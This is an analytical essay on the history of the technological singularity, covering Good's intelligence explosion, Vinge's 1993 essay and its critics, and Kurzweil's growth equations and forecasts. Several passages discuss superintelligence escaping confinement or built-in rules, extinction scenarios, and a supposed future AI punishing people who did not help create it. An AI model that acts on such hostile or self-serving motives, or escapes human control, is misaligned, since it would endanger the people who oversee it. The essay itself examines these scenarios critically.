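# The technological singularity and the fear of a malicious superintelligence

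## The idea of a technological singularity and where it came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Most writers who expect it think this intelligence will be a machine, though some have thought it could come from improved human brains or from people closely joined with computers. A "superintelligence" is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that would occur if machines designed better machines, which then designed even better ones.

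Mathematicians developed the idea of a technological singularity in the 1950s and 1960s, and a science-fiction writer gave it its current name in the early 1980s. By the 2000s it had a following, an institute and an annual conference. Some followers looked forward to the end of disease and drudgery. Others feared a superintelligent machine, and a few believed it might punish or reward them personally.

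### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The graph of the absolute value of x, for example, is a V with no definite slope at its tip.

A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, so exponential growth contains no singularity. But a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square becomes infinite by a fixed date, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to twenty years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a model that predicts this will fail some time before that date. Sandberg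 (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed such models and concluded that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where matter has collapsed to a density their equations cannot handle. Stephen Hawking, in a passage that the Long Now Foundation quotes, wrote that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down there. An outside observer never sees this happen, because no light escapes from within the event horizon, the boundary around the centre.

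Vernor Vinge, the novelist who applied the word "singularity" to technology, later explained his choice in notes for a conference talk (Vinge, 2005). He drew on the word's meaning in mathematics, a loss of regularity in which nothing need become infinite, and its meaning in physics, a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that technology cannot grow to infinity is therefore true but does not apply to what Vinge meant.

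### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

People extrapolated technological progress to a breaking point well before computers existed. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the rate at which coal output doubled, and then extended it to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

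The term "singularity" comes from a second-hand account of a conversation with John von Neumann. After von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for other mathematicians. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers often attribute the sentence to von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, and nothing in it concerns intelligent machines. It follows a remark about von Neumann's worry that future generations might lose interest in abstract science.

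"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term. Near such a point, a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, which would suit a future about which nothing can be said. Both men knew the term, but it is unclear whether either intended the comparison, since Ulam goes straight on to discuss von Neumann's sense of humour.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for the singularity in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The lecture was mostly about artificial neurons, but on the last page he wrote that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over the problems of science, and nobody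 would need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. Good wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared some critical size, and that many very good ones would follow soon afterwards. He therefore valued research on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. That page already contains much of the later argument about the danger of AI.

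Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) set out the steps. Good supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By "explosive" he meant only that science would advance far faster than it ever had before. He admitted that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he thought this unlikely.

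The most quoted version of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first two steps are hard to fault. The last is weaker, because the ability to design a better machine does not determine how much better the new one will be or how long the work will take. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total improvement would never reach twice the first.

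Good went on to call this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, and so assumes much of the control that the method is supposed to secure. In an extract from his book that Gizmodo published, the writer James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage nearly always drop the proviso. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine (late in life he changed his mind). For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to work on the dangers of an intelligence explosion, yet the quotation in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* stops just before the words about control.

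Good was less sure of the outcome than his opening sentence suggests. He estimated that the machine would be worth about a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. He was also wrong about dates. In 1959 he guessed that the machine would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half; in 1962 he named 1978; and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the machine would exist before the end of the century. These misses are a reason to distrust his timing, but they don't test the mechanism he proposed, because nobody had built the machine that was supposed to set it off.

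Vinge combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's term. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000 and won several Hugo awards for his fiction, according to Popular Science's March 2024 obituary, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In the central passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

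His complaint was partly professional. A novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. He did not explain how the greater intelligences would come about. Fisher and Severini note that he thought the process could not yet be predicted and did not matter. A decade later he developed the claim into an essay for a NASA symposium, and that version spread.

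Vinge distinguished his idea of the singularity from von Neumann's. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann had been thinking of technical progress so advanced that the situation became unknowable, whereas he himself saw the fundamental cause as the creation of something smarter than a human being. His readers did not always make this distinction. As early as 1989, a character in a story by Marc Stiegler explains the Singularity as Vinge's vision of a time when the rate of change overwhelms us, without mentioning a greater mind.

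### Three claims that share the name

By the 2000s, discussion of the singularity had become muddled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI and a co-founder of MIRI, responded by sorting it into three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a bold one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. A stronger version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues from long-run exponential trends.

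*The event horizon* is Vinge's view that a world with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from ours. In the stronger version of this view, nobody can predict anything about such a world, because predicting what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as it is.

The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from I. J. Good. If minds can improve minds, the improved minds can make further improvements. In the strong version of the idea, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

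Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose the human engineers at a computer chip company double the speed of their chips every two years for a century. Change accelerates, but anyone can predict it by extending the trend, and no machine has designed anything. Suppose instead that chips improve slowly and steadily, and that the company one day builds, by luck, a single machine wiser than any person, which neither the machine nor anyone else can improve. No one can predict what the machine will advise next, even though there is no acceleration or runaway improvement. Or suppose that after decades of steady progress the company writes a program that only lays out chips. The program designs a faster chip, runs on it, designs a still faster one, and within a month reaches a limit that physicists had calculated in advance. This is runaway improvement without a long history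 of acceleration, and its end was predictable.

Yudkowsky observes that the bold forms tend to contradict one another. A forecaster who extends Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, claims to foresee what is unforeseeable on the bold event-horizon view. The forecaster also assumes that machines working at electronic speed will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers.

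I think the bold event-horizon claim, in every version published so far, is the weakest of them because it confuses two kinds of prediction.

A weak chess player cannot predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can safely bet that it will win. People can likewise know something about where a greater mind's actions will lead without knowing each action, provided they know its goal.

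Yudkowsky's classification did not settle what people meant by the term. Sandberg later counted nine overlapping theories, according to Fisher and Severini. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way and described it as one steep exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This is a claim about acceleration, which someone could accept while rejecting Good's runaway intelligence explosion altogether.

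### The people who took it up

The ideas passed through a few overlapping groups. The Extropians were technological optimists, many of them in California, who gathered in the late 1980s around the magazine *Extropy* and hoped to overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human brain. Members of their e-mail list, and of others like it in the 1990s, often argued about Vinge's idea, and the young Yudkowsky was one of them. In 1991 an Extropian, Mark Potts, coined "Singularitarian" for a person who believed in the concept, but the word soon came to mean someone who worked to bring the event about. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later took the name MIRI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk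 of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and treats "singularity" as a later name for Good's idea. Yudkowsky also started the forum LessWrong in 2009. Its members discussed AI alongside decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and this mixture of interests explains much of what followed. In 2010 one of them posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had known of it and failed to help.

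### From a forecast to a threat

To fear such a punishment, a person has to accept four claims. The first is that a superintelligence will come. The second is that it will come fast, so that people have little chance to notice and correct a mistake. The third is that it will be hostile to human beings. The fourth is that it will have a reason to punish or reward people for what they did before it existed, even though it cannot change what they did.

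The four claims need separate arguments. Good's mechanism, if it works, supports the claim about speed but has no bearing on hostility; he thought the same explosion could end in Utopia or in extermination. Hostility also doesn't explain why a machine would punish people for their past, since it could kill them whatever they had done. Punishment might still serve some other purpose for a machine that hated nobody. Someone who thinks each claim has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at one in sixteen.

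Vinge's own claim is hard to reconcile with the predictions that a superintelligence will be cruel and that it will keep track of who helped to build it. In its strong form, the event-horizon view is that nobody can foresee what a greater mind would do, but people who fear a vengeful superintelligence have to assume that they can predict its motives in some detail.

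## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence ends the human era

Vinge made his full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, ten years after his piece in *Omni*. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He argued mostly by analogy, and some of his premises are much stronger than others.

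### Four routes and a date

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence could arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the two together counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since any one of them would be enough. But he acknowledged that the first three all relied on better computer hardware, so the routes are less independent than they look.

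Vinge concluded from decades of steady improvement in hardware that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge knew the hardware estimates were shaky. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the hardware might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

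As of December 2026, the thirty years in Vinge's 1993 forecast have passed, but his window up to 2030 has four years left. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the event as the creation of beings that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". That has not happened, though AI systems have solved problems that defeated generations of mathematicians. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which as many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on together. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) describes this and similar results in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, but still expects people to supply the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future. If he is right, the event will not happen by 2030. A forecast that was only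 a few years early would still be much more accurate than any of Good's.

### Why progress would feed on itself

Vinge's central argument is an analogy with human evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant in the world and eliminates the failures. People can test a course of action in their heads and reject it if it would fail, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge thought a machine that ran such simulations at far higher speed would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. The machine could also design a more intelligent successor, which could then design its own successor in less time. Whether these gains lead to a runaway increase in intelligence depends on how quickly they shrink from one machine to the next. Vinge expected developments that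 people had thought were a million years away to arrive within the next century.

Imagining something saves time only when the thinker already has a good model of it, and a chemist can't establish that a drug is safe just by thinking about it. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, made this point in a discussion of Vinge's concept that the economist Robin Hanson collected in 1998. More argued that very fast minds would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people and companies to cooperate, so change would speed up without a sudden break. Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition, though he thought a slow one would be much safer and hoped for it. In 2005 he said that a "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, while a "soft takeoff" would take years.

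More's objection is weakest in mathematics, where proofs don't require laboratory experiments. Klainerman writes that AI has affected mathematics more than any other area of science. This fits Vinge's account of why thinking is faster than trial and error, but it also suggests that progress will be slower in other fields.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind would think as people do, only faster. At a million times human speed, the figure he used, it would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be a different kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what it would be like.

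Vinge used a dog to illustrate the difference between weak and strong superintelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living", and plainly thought it would not. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that people would guess better about the future if they thought about the strong kind. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at far higher rates than speech or writing allows, so that pieces of a mind could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought this new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, lasting minds with slow links between them.

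The dog example suggests that speed alone may not be enough. But Vinge added in passing that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. People, unlike dogs, study brains and build machines that reason. A fast human-like mind could spend its 2,700 years a day on such rewiring, so the weak kind of superhumanity might well produce the strong kind. The mind might also get stuck, as human researchers so far have in trying to make people cleverer.

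### Why a ban would fail

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states that each believe the first to achieve superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this might be an extinction event.

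The argument has a gap, however, because a government that truly believed nobody could control the machine would gain nothing by building it first, just as it would gain nothing by being the first to release a plague it could not contain. Competitors would therefore race to the end only if they thought they would control the result, or if they could not tell which advance would be the dangerous one. The second possibility is more worrying, because Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who took it, who would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". His conclusion is too strong because he did not discuss whether states could check on one another well enough for each to trust that the others were keeping to a ban.

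Vinge also doubted that confining a superhuman mind, or building rules into it, would keep people safe. The remaining hope was that people were still free to influence how the process began, though he wrote that, as with starting an avalanche, they might not know which small push was the right one.

### Extinction and the treatment of animals

Vinge thought the world after the singularity could be "pretty bad". Klainerman traces today's warnings of human extinction to Vinge's 1983 article. However, the lines he quotes are about a world beyond our understanding, and Good had already mentioned extermination in 1958. Vinge did name physical extinction as a possibility in his 1993 essay, but he said it might not be the scariest one.

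Vinge reasoned from the range of ways people treat animals, though he thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible in this case. A superhuman mind would still have uses for things about as intelligent as a person, such as running a device or serving as a component of a larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a devotion to a single task that would put a person in a mental hospital today. They need not be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to human beings left.

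This outcome requires no malice. A farmer who keeps hens in small cages wants cheap eggs and does not want to hurt the hens. But farmers keep hens because they have no cheaper way to produce eggs. A superhuman mind that needed a signal processor could presumably design one that had nothing like a human mind, and Vinge gave no reason why it would not.

Vinge later became more hopeful. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies in the Hanson discussion, he wrote that people who reason from our treatment of animals have much to fear, but that bacteria and business corporations were better models. Very different types of bacteria pass genes to one another, and when a company fails, its staff usually take what they know to other companies. Competition of this sort need not destroy the losers. In 2007, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, Vinge was not convinced that AIs would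 exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. When his host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us, he answered, "About four hours."

The 1993 essay also includes what Vinge called the Meta-Golden Rule, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing it in the 1960s and credited it to Good, although he could not find the source. He thought it a wonderful idea, but most of his friends did not believe it, and he found its payoff hard to state in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

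The ordinary golden rule can benefit those who follow it because neighbours can return a kindness or an injury. A hen can do neither, and a superintelligence has no obvious reason to care how people treated hens. Vinge suggested only that if people managed to treat weaker beings as they would want stronger ones to treat them, this might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in the universe. Human kindness to animals would be evidence about how powerful minds behave, and the evidence from farming so far is not encouraging. But that kindness would not cause a machine to be kind, and someone who freed their hens in the hope of better treatment later would be mistaking evidence for a cause.

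### The case for improving people instead

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, his term for using computers and networks to make people more capable, would be a safer path. He thought it was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Intelligence amplification was also already under way without anyone planning it. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software that would make groups smarter than their members, and research on connecting computers directly to nerves. He expected most from the internet, which he thought might bring about the singularity first.

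By the end of the essay, Vinge was less sure of his proposals. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human one. He claimed only that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. In 2005 he added two arguments for amplification. Amplified researchers might be able to keep up with events as the runaway approached, and the internet could let huge numbers of thoughtful people watch and advise. He wanted the research to be public and to benefit as many people as possible, because he did not think anyone could ban secret military work.

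Chess is a small test of how long such a partnership lasts. For some years after organisers began holding contests of the kind he proposed, a good player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If other work goes the same way, amplification will only delay the point at which people lose control.

### Whether the future becomes unknowable

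Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the 2007 talk, he said events beyond it were as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. Most people he discussed the singularity with doubted that machines could ever match human minds. The contributors to Hanson's collection mostly objected to the claim that nobody could know what came next.

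Hanson argued that a greater mind need not be incomprehensible to a lesser one. A goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, so they should be able to understand a greater mind in general terms, even if slowly.

Finney (1998), writing on the Extropians' mailing list, thought that even the comparison with insects gave some hope. Insects understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world that works quite well for dealing with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, who sometimes try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict some simple things about a greater mind without following its thoughts. The comparison also shows how limited such knowledge can be, since instinct gave cockroaches no way to predict that people would invent insecticide.

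Selection may allow some predictions of this simple kind. If many superhuman minds compete for resources and copy themselves, the sorts that copy themselves most will become common, whatever they think about. The argument fails if there is only one such mind and it has no rivals. Economics also offers predictions. Hanson estimated that if total computing power came to drive the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double about every two years, compared with more than twenty at recent rates. His estimate may be wrong, but it is a definite forecast about a world with superhuman minds, and the fact that those minds would be cleverer than us is not enough reason to reject it.

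The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if the singularity were completely unknowable, people would have no reason to try to steer it, because they could not tell which actions would help. This objection applies particularly to Vinge, who had urged people to choose the initial conditions carefully.

In his reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that the strong claim was true. He still found a milder claim very credible, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. He had also come to find a more ordinary picture of superhumanity plausible. The conscious part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on vast unconscious machinery, and the whole mind would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable"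 stopped clever people from thinking about what came next, and had asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, doing so was a matter of life and death.

Hanson concluded that Vinge's concept seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed. That is a little harsh, but the milder claim still allows general forecasts about growth and competition. Those forecasts would not help predict whether a machine would bear a grudge against particular people, because that would depend on its own aims.

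Another contributor to the mailing list, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity is really a horizon that moves ahead as people become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way. He preferred the word "singularity" because the change might be so great that the result would no longer be the same person. A child develops from an embryo, he wrote, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had reached a new horizon.

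Technology executives have since taken up the image of the horizon. On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* (2025) says he meant the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. That June, Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

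Klainerman takes the executives to mean a point of no return, whereas Vinge cared more that nobody outside a black hole can see in. Altman, however, made predictions years ahead. He expected AI systems to produce novel insights in 2026, thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027, and believed that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit". If people can adapt to the change as it comes and forecast it year by year, the human era has not ended in Vinge's sense. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, made a similar complaint before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he wrote that none of the executives had defined "singularity" and that people could still look ahead.

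### What to expect if no singularity comes

Vinge never regarded the singularity as certain. In 1998 he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by a future in which people never learn to manage complex software. He spent most of the 2007 talk on futures without a singularity, though he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

Vinge called the singularity's failure to arrive the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, computers become more powerful, but nobody can write software that makes full use of them. Larger and larger projects collapse, some so badly that money cannot hide it. A fault in a fully automatic air traffic system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers stop asking for faster chips they cannot use, so manufacturers slow development before reaching any physical limit. The world ends up with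 superb entertainment and enormous databases that nobody can properly exploit. In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

Vinge did not think people would be safe in such a world. In one of his three scenarios, countries under environmental stress return to nuclear confrontation and destroy civilisation in one "bad afternoon". In another, population falls peacefully, education spreads and a long golden age follows. The third is an endless cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. He thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope of surviving this cycle.

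Vinge's predictions are useful because they include signs that would count against a singularity, and so far those signs have not appeared. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against the singularity if programming methods stayed deterministic. If programmers of very powerful computers turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Demand for hardware has also continued, and Altman describes a cycle in which the economic value of AI pays for more computing infrastructure.

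True technological unemployment, one of the signs Vinge expected on the way to a singularity, is harder to find. In 1993 he predicted that automation would eventually cause it by taking over higher and higher levels of work. Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers had held back on hiring partly because of AI but were planning to add staff again, and that some wanted to rehire people they had laid off.

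## Kurzweil's argument from exponential trends

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, argued from data, whereas Vinge had argued mostly by analogy. He claimed that a century of falling computing costs made the date of the singularity roughly predictable. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out the argument, and his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, made it famous. He expects people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence will be partly human.

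### A series of S-curves

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that any evolutionary process speeds up exponentially, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. For example, engineers use current computers to design new ones. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate. He applies the claim to life as well as to machines. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web spread in less than ten years.

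Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. He counts five technologies in the history of computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. If engineers switch to a new technology whenever the old one levels off, the S-curves join into one long curve that keeps rising.

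Kurzweil plotted 49 machines by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Growth of this kind, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, is called doubly exponential.

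Kurzweil thinks most forecasters miss exponential trends because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. His equations model computing power, which is much easier to measure.

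### The equations

Kurzweil set out a model in the 2001 essay and tidied it up in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. In this model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

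V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows by the same percentage every year. Both knowledge and computing power therefore rise exponentially.

This does not explain the upward bend in his chart, so he added money. He assumed that N, the resources people devote to computing, also grows exponentially, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

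dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

If W₀ is the amount of knowledge at the start, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)]

which is an exponential inside an exponential.

For example, suppose knowledge initially grows at a rate that would double it in ten years. If spending stays constant, knowledge doubles every decade. If spending doubles every decade, the growth rate of knowledge does too, and knowledge after t years is W = W₀ exp(2^(t/10) − 1).

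| Years from the start | Knowledge if spending is constant | Knowledge if spending doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 30 | 8 | 1,100 |
| 40 | 16 | 3.3 million |

The huge difference between the columns comes entirely from the assumption about spending. Computing cannot take a growing share of the economy forever, so spending on it must eventually grow no faster than the economy. The model also assumes that a calculation adds as much to knowledge late in the process as it did early on, when discoveries may have been easier to make.

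Kurzweil rejected a more extreme model, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite by a fixed date. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine, since matter and energy appear to be finite, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential better. He preferred a gentler extra term, W ln W, which he based on the value of a network. When the internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. He took its value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, n, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to n log n.

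His equation is then dW/dt = W + W ln W. The book mistakenly gives the solution as exp(eᵗ), which solves dW/dt = W ln W instead. The correct solution is exp(Ceᵗ − 1), where C depends on the starting value. This is also doubly exponential, so his conclusion still holds. Doubly exponential growth is finite at any given time, so critics who object that nothing can grow to infinity are attacking a claim he never made. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he called the word "singularity" a metaphor and repeated that rates of change would not become infinite.

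### How he reached 2045

Kurzweil got his dates by fitting a curve to the twentieth-century machines. By his formula, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 this gives one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion a second. He then estimated the capacity of the human brain. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, though the appendix uses 10¹⁶. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing by about 2023, and one cent buys it by about 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he equated with ten billion human brains.

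His best-known predictions are that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind the second date. He expected the world to be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all living human brains. (This is a little ahead of his own formula, which for 2045 gives about a fortieth of that power per dollar.)

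*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since the book, notes that Kurzweil never explained why the threshold should be a billion and not a million or a trillion. On his curve, either would move the date by only about seven years. Changing his estimate of the brain's computing power also has a limited effect on the timing. He wrote that a detailed simulation of every neuron might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his usual figure, but this would delay brain-scale computing for $1,000 by only about nine years. An error in the growth rate would shift these dates far more.

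Kurzweil's forecast leaves a long gap, sixteen years, between human-level AI and the singularity. Vinge thought the transition might take less than 100 hours. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a computer which reached human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", because machines can share what they learn and run much faster than neurons. If so, his curve should bend sharply after 2029, when the machines start to design computers, but he extended it to 2049 without such a bend.

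### What $1,000 bought in 2023

*Halfway to the Singularity* compares Kurzweil's hardware forecast with the data in his 2024 book and finds that in 2023, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of what he had predicted. His formula reaches that level in about 2017. The kind of calculation doesn't explain the shortfall, because in 2001 he had already assumed a switch to the simple calculations that neural networks use, and expected this to make computing at least 100 times cheaper.

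In the 2024 book, Kurzweil says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, which means that computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen or seventeen months. But his formula predicted an improvement of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, because it assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. By his own estimate, the doubling time was about one year in 2001, so it has lengthened instead.

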